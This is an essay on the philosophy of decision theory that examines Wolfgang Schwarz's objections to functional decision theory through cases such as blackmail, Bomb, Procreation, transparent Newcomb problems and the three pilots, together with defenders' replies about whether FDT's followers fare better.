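This helps to settle an argument between Schwarz and James, a commenter who set out to "correct the record" in October 2022. James objected that Schwarz had got the theory wrong, because FDT does recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. That is true for any fixed error rate. Schwarz conceded that FDT may recommend paying the $1, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is, but asked whether James denied that it would recommend refusing if the blackmailer were reliable enough. James left no answer on the blog. The formula shows that Schwarz was right, since for any fixed demand there is an accuracy above which FDT recommends refusing.

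Schwarz's own wording had invited the objection. James quoted him as assuming only that the blackmailer is "not infallible". The post now also calls her "extremely reliable", which Schwarz probably added later. In the LessWrong exchange he described her as only "fairly good", which is too weak for his example, where exposure would mean ruin. If she is right 99% of the time, FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 only when exposure would cost less than $99.

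Before the blackmailer decides, someone who would refuse is better off on average by pd − (1 − p)L, which is never more than d. In the $1 case, the victim therefore accepts ruin for a policy that was worth less than a dollar to him. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* objects to such lopsided stakes because they tempt people to choose the safe option out of fear. But Schwarz's argument doesn't depend on them. Suppose the victim loses 1 by paying and 9 by refusing, and the blackmailer is right 95% of the time. FDT still implies that someone who has already received the demand should lose 9 instead of 1.

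### MIRI's nearest answer

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares seems to have answered Schwarz's review in public. The closest thing to an answer is MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a reply by Soares to an anonymous correspondent that came out before the review. He argues that a deterministic agent will do only one thing, so each of her other "possible" acts contradicts a full enough description of the world. On his view, deciding settles which descriptions are contradictory, and a good decision theory makes the ones with bad outcomes contradictory.

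Soares applies this to XOR Blackmail, the case of the letter about termites. He thinks that even after receiving the letter, the homeowner should act as though she did not yet know whether her situation is consistent, rather than reason from the fact that the letter came. If she refuses to pay, it is contradictory for the letter to arrive when there are no termites.

In the same way, refusing a perfect blackmailer is inconsistent with having received a demand. But Schwarz's blackmailer is not perfect, so someone who refuses her may still have received one. Soares says that the point is to make bad futures impossible "or at least very unlikely", but once the demand has arrived, the unlikely event has already happened. XOR Blackmail is also an easy case for Soares, because paying there achieves nothing and CDT also recommends refusing, whereas in Schwarz's case paying would save the victim.

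### The twins

In the LessWrong exchange, Schwarz said he should not have called FDT's advice in Prisoner's Dilemma with a Twin "insane", because the case is tricky. He still thinks Twinky should confess, since he regards this as a Newcomb problem and is a two-boxer. He grants that people who stay silent in this situation fare better than those who confess, but he thinks the right question is what Twinky herself should do.

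The twin case differs from Blackmail because Twinky does not know what her clone will do, so she can stay silent without disregarding anything she has observed. EDT and FDT both recommend silence. One can consistently stay silent in this case and pay the blackmailer. Another LessWrong commenter leans this way, ranking EDT first and CDT last, largely because of Joe Carlsmith's version of the twin case.

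Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, imagines a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself, and a perfect copy of it light-years away that receives the same inputs. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000, and one that cooperates alone gets nothing. The two always act alike, so if one writes a word on its whiteboard, the same word appears on the other's whiteboard with no delay. Carlsmith concludes that you can "control" events you have no causal interaction with, and calls this "a wild and disorienting fact".

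Carlsmith's argument is hard to resist for exact copies. Under CDT, the agent should defect for the same reason that Twinky should confess, but the agent knows that the two copies cannot act differently. One reader of the essay raised a difficulty, though. Suppose both copies have defected. We can prove that if one had cooperated, the other would have too, because they are identical. We can also prove that the other would still have defected, because a deterministic system with those inputs was bound to defect and anything follows from supposing that it did not. So Carlsmith's argument needs the same account of counterpossibles that FDT lacks, although in this case it's fairly obvious which of the two statements an agent should use.

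In November 2022, while discussing D's autopilots, Schwarz imagined a similar case in which three human pilots steer a plane by majority vote and reason from the same data. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of them, in which case it would be best to divert. Each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which would suggest that something is wrong. Under CDT, it therefore seems that all three should vote to divert, though intuitively they should fly on. Schwarz called this "at first glance, perplexing" and noted that such a case would be relatively easy to set up. It seems to conflict with his earlier claim that he knew of no case that CDT gets wrong.

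### The full box

Newcomb's Problem with Transparent Boxes depends on the exact rule the predictor uses to fill the box. Schwarz writes that the predictor puts in the million if she has predicted that the participant will one-box. But a participant might take one box on seeing the million and both boxes otherwise. Either prediction would then come true, so Schwarz's rule doesn't determine whether the predictor fills the box. Yudkowsky and Soares's rule settles this case because their predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

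The difference affects Schwarz's complaint that a participant who sees an empty box also fares better if she follows CDT. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, the prediction doesn't depend on what she would do on seeing an empty box, so FDT also tells her to take the $1,000, and the theories disagree only about the full box.

In May 2020 D suggested a case with the same structure as this problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker, but without a rescue or a promise. In Schwarz's reconstruction, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday, though she cannot make him pay. She convinces him that she gave him $20 because she had worked out on Monday that FDT recommends returning the $9, which amused her. Otherwise she would have given him $10. FDT implies that Fred should return the $9, because it compares the $11 he would then have left with the $10 he would have received if FDT recommended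 keeping the money, even though he already has $20 in his wallet. Few people would feel that Fred ought to pay. This suggests that the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay depends largely on his promise and the driver's kindness.

Still, one-boxing with transparent boxes appeals to more people than Schwarz's bet would suggest. Bentham's Bulldog, who shares his verdict, grants that many find it intuitive. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that many one-boxers in an undergraduate class accepted it after some discussion. They argued that committing to one box makes the million likely. He agrees that someone who learns of the experiment before the prediction should bind herself to one-box if she can. But he thinks she would then carry out her plan like an automaton, without deciding anything when the time came. In his view, a rational agent might end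 up one-boxing but can't rationally decide to.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* uses this idea to defend FDT. It proposes that everyone should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who does this acts as FDT recommends, out of a kind of loyalty to her past self. But the essay describes this as a study of how to force our future selves "to be irrational", and it leaves the question of which choices are rational to decision theory, so its defence does not contradict Schwarz.

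### Bomb

MacAskill offers a more extreme case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

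FDT implies that she should take Left. If her function yields "Left", there is almost certainly no bomb, and she saves $100. Under FDT, she should take Right only if she considers burning to death worse than losing about a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill finds this much less plausible than even the worst implications of CDT or EDT. It violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and what each option would give her, should choose the option with the highest utility. He thinks a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well if one objects that nobody should be completely certain of such things.

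One LessWrong commenter calls Soares's piece the best answer to Bomb, and says that asking what benefits the agent "at this point" assumes CDT and would equally justify two-boxing in the original Newcomb's Problem. This is wrong, because EDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's Problem but taking Right in Bomb, since the agent knows where the bomb is.

Rejecting Guaranteed Payoffs makes more sense for defenders. An AI alignment researcher who volunteered for a debate in *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* thinks the principle rules out a wide class of desirable behaviour. Paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker looks like an example. Once in the city, a selfish hitchhiker is certain that she will be $1,000 richer if she doesn't pay. Anyone who thinks she should pay purely out of self-interest has to give up the principle, but someone who thinks she should pay because she promised can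 keep it by counting a broken promise as a bad outcome.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives a different defence. The predictor's note gives the agent information only if the predictor worked out what she would do on reading it. The predictor is then much like a ransomware gang that attacks only the companies it expects to pay. A company that refuses to pay avoids almost every attack but suffers badly in the rare one made by mistake. On this account, critics judge the one bad case while defenders judge the whole policy, and the meaning of "rational" does not settle which is correct. Schwarz's remark about neutral premises makes much the same point. But a real company that refuses may also discourage later attacks, which is a reason that CDT recognises too, and neither MacAskill's agent nor Schwarz's victim has that reason.

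### Procreation

Schwarz's last case involves no predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there would be a significant probability that he would not exist, and he would much rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT implies that he should have children, although he already exists and nothing he does can change that.

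FDT's advice here also depends on a threshold. Suppose he values a miserable life at 60, a happy childless one at 100 and not existing at 0. He would get 60 if FDT recommended having children. If it recommended against, he would have a probability q of not existing, so his expected value would be 100 × (1 − q). According to FDT, he should therefore have children if q is above 40%.

James and the commenter from January 2019 both replied that the story is impossible. They argued that if the father faced exactly the same choice, his own existence must have depended on the grandfather's choice, and so on back, yet some ancestor must have lacked this reason to have children. Schwarz answered James that he had claimed only that the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice. This seems enough to stop the regress, because FDT works from an agent's beliefs, and the first man in the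 line could have mistakenly believed the same about his own father. Schwarz said he was willing to be corrected by a proper application of FDT to the case, but not by "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement".

Defenders also call the comparison unfair, because a follower of CDT whose father followed FDT can remain childless without casting doubt on his own existence. The LessWrong reaction therefore proposed Procreation*, in which the father followed whatever theory the son follows. Sons who follow FDT then exist but are miserable, while those who follow CDT mostly never exist. Heighn, a defender of FDT, reversed the original case so that the father always follows CDT. A son who follows FDT can then stay childless and be happy, whereas one who follows CDT probably would not have been born.

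The blogger omnizoid replies in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that anyone facing the choice already exists, and so has no reason to care how many people who reason like him come to exist. The variants show that one can construct such a story against either theory, but they don't give the man in Schwarz's story a reason to make himself miserable. The appeal to commitment doesn't help much either. A blackmail victim could have bound himself before the blackmailer made her prediction, but this man could not have bound himself before his father chose.

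## Whether followers of the theory do better

Defenders of FDT usually answer complaints about its advice by pointing to its results. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as their most important argument. They write that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because its followers get more of what they want out of life. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

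### Keeping score

If two people receive the same blackmail demand, or see the same full box, the one who follows CDT ends up with more. By that measure, Schwarz says, CDT does better in all the cases where FDT is supposed to win by refusing or leaving money behind. But an agent's theory also affects which problems she faces, since someone known to follow FDT will receive fewer demands. Schwarz thinks it makes sense to count this too, as long as it results from the agent's own dispositions. The question is then which rule an engineer should choose for an agent meant to collect as much utility as possible over its lifetime. He grants that, in the actual world, people who care only about themselves might get more lifetime utility from FDT than from CDT. In Procreation, however, he cannot see even a statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better.

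In January 2019 Schwarz told a commenter that he preferred a different test, which is to take many kinds of decision problem, ignore how anyone got into them, and compare how well followers of each theory choose. Selfish followers of CDT generally win on this test. He added that he could not prove this test was better.

Schwarz's open textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, contains an argument that explains the appeal of taking both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's Problem. Suppose a friend who knows what is in the opaque box will signal which choice would get you more. She will signal that you should take both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, because you get an extra thousand either way. You therefore know her advice without looking, and can follow it even if you have no such friend. Followers of EDT reject this advice, though they know it is best in light of all the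 facts. They would even pay the demon who predicts their choice £100,000 not to show them the contents. If the demon is right 95% of the time, one-boxing is worth £950,000 to them while the box is closed. If they saw inside, they would take both boxes, and they value that prospect at only £51,000. Followers of FDT have no need to pay, since they would one-box even with the box open, but they would then be rejecting the friend's advice when they can see what is in the box.

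One-boxers still end up richer. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a 2021 post on a book by Arif Ahmed, Schwarz answers that one-boxers had better options. A one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would have had nothing by taking one. Similarly, people who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a first-class ticket doesn't make them rich.

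That comparison will not persuade many one-boxers, because the predictor responds to how people choose and the airline doesn't make anyone rich for choosing first class. Schwarz has a better example, from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. EDT recommends the Red Sox whatever she tells you, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. People who follow this advice lose 70 cents a game on average, while followers of CDT bet on the Yankees and gain 70 cents. So anyone who defends EDT by pointing to rich one-boxers has to explain why these losses don't count against it.

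Ahmed replies that we should judge a choice by what the agent could foresee from her evidence when she made it. Someone who knows that she will win her bet can foresee getting $2 if she bets on the Red Sox. Schwarz objects that this is just how EDT calculates what is foreseeable, so Ahmed assumes the theory his argument was meant to support.

Schwarz thinks there is a more general problem with judging theories by how well their followers do. If a host offers followers of CDT a five-star menu and followers of EDT a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread, the better dinner proves nothing about CDT. A fair comparison must be between people who faced the same choice, but what counts as the same choice depends on the theory. Ahmed groups people by the information they had, and one-boxers then do better in Newcomb's Problem. Schwarz groups them by everything outside their control, including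 the contents of the box, and two-boxers do better. Supporters of FDT group people who see a full box with people who see an empty one, and followers of FDT do better. Schwarz admits that he has no neutral argument for his own grouping. Caspar Oesterheld, who also writes on decision theory, similarly argues that choosing a measure of performance is probably just as hard as choosing a theory, because each plausible measure goes with a plausible theory.

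Yudkowsky and Soares tried to get around this by restricting their claim to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". Schwarz asks what kind of dependence they mean. If they mean evidential dependence, EDT will often beat FDT. If they mean subjunctive dependence, a follower of CDT will say that Newcomb's Problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems over the long run, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

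A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* thinks all this is evasive, since the winners are simply the agents with the highest expected value. But which agents those are depends on whether we calculate expected value with the probabilities from before or after the agent looked into the box.

### Judging acts and judging agents

MacAskill suspects that FDT and its rivals are answers to different questions. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he collects passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares measure success by what FDT agents achieve, averages over many repetitions of one problem, expected utility, results in practice, and results in worlds other than the agent's own. He thinks they are most often asking which theory would get an agent the most utility over her lifetime if she followed it.

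MacAskill distinguishes the question of whether a theory's followers do better, which is about decision procedures, from the question of what makes an act right. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She does better with rules such as not bringing her queen out too early. CDT and EDT are proposals about which acts are right. If FDT says an act is right when it conforms to the best procedure, MacAskill argues, it is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT.

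Schwarz also doubts that FDT is the best procedure to follow. If he knew what was in the boxes in Newcomb's problem and his daughter did not, he would want her to follow CDT. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow any other procedure. He adds that no human brain could carry out the calculations of any of these theories from moment to moment, so the best procedure for a person is a collection of rules of thumb.

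Abram Demski replied that updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, supplies a precise measure. Under UDT, an agent should adopt the policy with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities she had before she observed anything. MacAskill objected that if you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus, this measure seems to favour avocado. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what you learn, and that "choose whichever you turn out to like" has higher expected utility than "choose avocado" even by your old probabilities.

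This handles the sandwich example and gives defenders of FDT a definite claim about who does better. But someone who has seen the bomb in MacAskill's case knows more than she did before, and she still needs a reason to let her old probabilities decide what she does. Demski's reason is that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should then judge them on the whole set-up. Schwarz does specify how his blackmail victim came to receive a demand, but he thinks it is irrelevant.

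MacAskill's alternative, which he calls global CDT, is to use CDT to evaluate everything. On this view, defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because others can tell what sort of person you are. The blogger omnizoid makes the same distinction in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, saying that nobody denies one-boxers are better off on average, but that decision theories are not about what kind of agent to be. Heighn replies in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that they are. A commenter on omnizoid's post asked what "rational" is supposed to achieve if following CDT only lets him write in his diary how rational he is. A defender of global CDT can answer that people should become cooperators when they can, as FDT also recommends. Global CDT differs from FDT in the case of someone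 who has failed to become a cooperator, or who has become one and now faces a choice where cooperating leaves her worse off.

### Problems that followers of FDT lose

Even if lifetime success were the right test, FDT would not always pass it. In his review, Schwarz mentions someone who wants to punish followers of FDT. The commenter from January 2019 replied that no theory can protect its followers from someone who punishes them for following it. That is fair, but Schwarz later found a case in which FDT fails the test even though nobody asks about the agent's theory.

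In Newcomb's Revenge, from Schwarz's 2022 post on binding, the boxes look the same as in Newcomb's Problem. But this demon has tried to predict what the agent would do in the original problem, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since there is no reason not to. If both demons predict correctly, the payoffs are as follows.

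| What the agent would do in Newcomb's Problem | Payoff there | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the payoff depends on behaviour in a different dilemma. Schwarz does not see why that should matter. One demon rewards a disposition to one-box and the other a disposition to two-box, and we can't say which an agent is more likely to meet without knowing more about the world.

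FDT can adapt to this if the agent expects it, because the second demon also predicts her output for Newcomb's Problem. If both demons are right 99% of the time, a disposition to one-box gains an agent $979,000 on average when she meets the first demon and costs her $980,000 when she meets the second. So a follower of FDT who expects to meet each of them equally often should two-box in Newcomb's Problem. The case therefore shows that one-boxing has no general advantage, as Schwarz wanted to show, but not that FDT gives bad advice to an agent who knows her environment.

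The story of Alice, who gave Fred $20 because FDT recommends handing $9 back, raises a different difficulty. In D's first version, Fred had earned the money by walking her dog. Alice considers only what FDT recommends, whatever theory Fred follows. Fred keeps all $20 if he follows CDT, but only $11 if he follows FDT, because he returns the other $9. D calls this fair "by any normal definition", because Alice treats everyone alike.

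Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Fred's pay doesn't depend on his own behaviour unless he follows FDT. If he follows CDT, he profits from a reputation that other people earned. If Alice had instead worked out what Fred himself would do, he would end up with $11 under FDT and $10 under CDT. But Fred hands over the money because of FDT's own rule, under which agents consider what would happen if FDT recommended an act, and not only what would happen if they were disposed to do it.

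James, the commenter from October 2022, argued that it doesn't matter how contrived such cases are. He compared them to unit tests, the small checks programmers run on pieces of code. Each thought experiment would be written as a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a theory would pass if its strategy scored highest. James claimed that only FDT passes every test, and that a theory that does so should also do well in ordinary life. Schwarz answered that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post. Writing the program would not settle what counts as passing, because the programmer has to choose when the test starts. In the transparent problem, one-boxing scores higher if the test starts before the demon makes her prediction, but two-boxing scores higher if it starts when the agent sees the full box.

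### Trust, and agents who want something else

Defenders also argue that problems where FDT does better are much more common than those where it does worse. In April 2023 a commenter on Newcomb's Revenge wrote that vengeful demons are rare, while people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust. The commenter cited *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, a 2014 essay on Soares's blog Minding Our Way. Soares argues that people continually reveal how they make decisions through their faces, posture and habits, and that others act on what they notice. He gives the example of two people he knows who can't hold down jobs and blame bad luck. Each time they act unreliably, they think it is the best option available, but neither can do so and still seem reliable to others.

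His example is a job interview. A candidate who seems confident gets a job worth $100,000, whether she acts boldly or timidly. A candidate who seems shy gets nothing if she acts timidly, and gets laughed at if she acts boldly, which is as bad as losing $10. Candidates seem confident beforehand if they are going to act boldly, and shy if they are going to act timidly. Once the interview has begun, CDT recommends timidity, because it never does worse than boldness and may spare her being laughed at. So a candidate who reasons this way arrives looking shy and doesn't get the job.

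The predictor in this example is an ordinary interviewer, which makes it more persuasive than examples with a demon. But Soares grants that people usually handle such situations well, partly because their sense of honour and fairness changes the payoffs. Schwarz also appeals to such values in his reply to the commenter. He agrees that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people cared only about money, pleasure or years in prison, but says they also care about integrity, other people and punishing unfair offers.

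Schwarz answers an argument from evolution. Situations like Blackmail and the twins' dilemma have probably come up often in our history, so one might expect evolution to have favoured people who refuse in the first and cooperate in the second. Schwarz thinks evolution could have done this by changing what people want. If Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, CDT recommends silence, which adds nothing to their combined sentence if the clone confesses and takes eight years off it if the clone stays silent. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin Stormy along with himself than submit, CDT recommends refusing. Schwarz credits the idea to Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*. If he were building an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would make it follow CDT and care what happens to others. It would still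 two-box in Newcomb's Problem, but that situation "practically never arises".

James objected that this abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. He argued that if we may repair a theory's results by giving the agent new desires, we no longer have a standard for judging theories and would have to give up on provably correct artificial general intelligence. Schwarz's proposal indeed doesn't help an agent who is selfish and wants to stay that way, so a selfish Twinky still gets five years. But Schwarz thinks she should confess, so he isn't trying to solve her problem. His proposal does show what he meant it to show, that the success of people who cooperate is no evidence for FDT.

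Designing Donald to be proud has a drawback that Schwarz does not discuss. A proud Donald would refuse every blackmailer, even one who makes demands at random and whom no reputation would deter. A follower of FDT would pay that blackmailer, because refusing would not have prevented the demand.

### Binding and commitment

Nearly everyone agrees with Schwarz that an agent who learns of Newcomb's Problem before the prediction should bind herself to one-boxing if she can. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that ideally rational agents must be able to bind themselves, because this ability also helps with several puzzles about infinite series of choices. Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic to this view. Christopher Meacham has compared it to the claim that ideally rational agents must be able to randomise, which Schwarz has defended in print but Meacham thinks is clearly false.

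Wolfgang Spohn goes further and recommends that people bind themselves to one-box even if they have no reason to expect Newcomb's Problem. Schwarz describes how one might get from there to FDT. First, people bind themselves to do whatever successful agents do in each kind of problem. Then someone suggests that they can choose each act because successful agents are disposed to choose it, instead of doing it blindly. Schwarz objects to the first step with Newcomb's Revenge, where people who bind themselves to one-box lose a million.

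In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026), Elias Schmied proposes that people commit themselves to acting as FDT recommends without calling those acts rational. He illustrates this with a version of Bomb in which taking the safe box means spending a few hours cleaning. The agent weeps and reaches for the safe box, but finds that she can't betray her past self, so she takes the box with the bomb and dies. Schmied thinks this account makes her death easier to understand than FDT's explanation does.

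The commitment matches FDT's advice only if the agent makes it early enough. A follower of CDT has no reason to commit for the sake of predictions already made, because she can't affect them. Schmied replies that humans can mostly ignore this, as nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail. He also admits that he prefers a different framing and thinks this one ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions.

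In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter called Wei objected to giving up the word "rational". He thought it made no sense to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational when no one had ruled out a theory on which they should always be rational. For Wei, making acts and plans agree is one of the main aims of the project. Schwarz sees no need for them to agree, so he can accept most of what Schmied proposes.

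### The three pilots

The most difficult case for Schwarz is one he worked out in *The three pilots problem for CDT*, in which three pilots steer a spaceship to Betelgeuse by majority vote. If cosmic rays hit a pilot, that pilot votes at random, and the crew should divert to a service station for treatment.

As before, a healthy pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which suggests that one of them has been hit. A crew that follows CDT therefore seems bound to stop almost every time for treatment nobody needs, while a crew that follows EDT will continue. The case resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, except that all three pilots want the same thing, so making them care more about each other would not help.

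Schwarz found what he calls "a tiny loophole", which is that healthy pilots might also disagree if CDT allows either vote. He therefore looked for equilibria, or patterns of voting in which no healthy pilot would do better by voting differently. In one, every healthy pilot votes to divert. In the other two, the pilots randomise, and if the chance of a hit is 1%, they vote to continue with a probability of either 0.9995 or 0.0005. If rational agents may aim for any of the three equilibria, each pilot should again vote to divert. But if they must choose the best one, they vote to continue with a probability of 0.9995 and almost certainly reach Betelgeuse. Schwarz is inclined to accept that rational agents must choose the best equilibrium.

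This requirement adds considerably to CDT. At the equilibrium Schwarz favours, a pilot expects as much from voting to divert as from voting to continue, so the expected consequences of her own vote give her no reason to prefer continuing. She votes to continue because the whole crew does better at that equilibrium, which is close to the kind of reason defenders of FDT give. The requirement doesn't help the twins, though. Confessing is better for each of them whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess.
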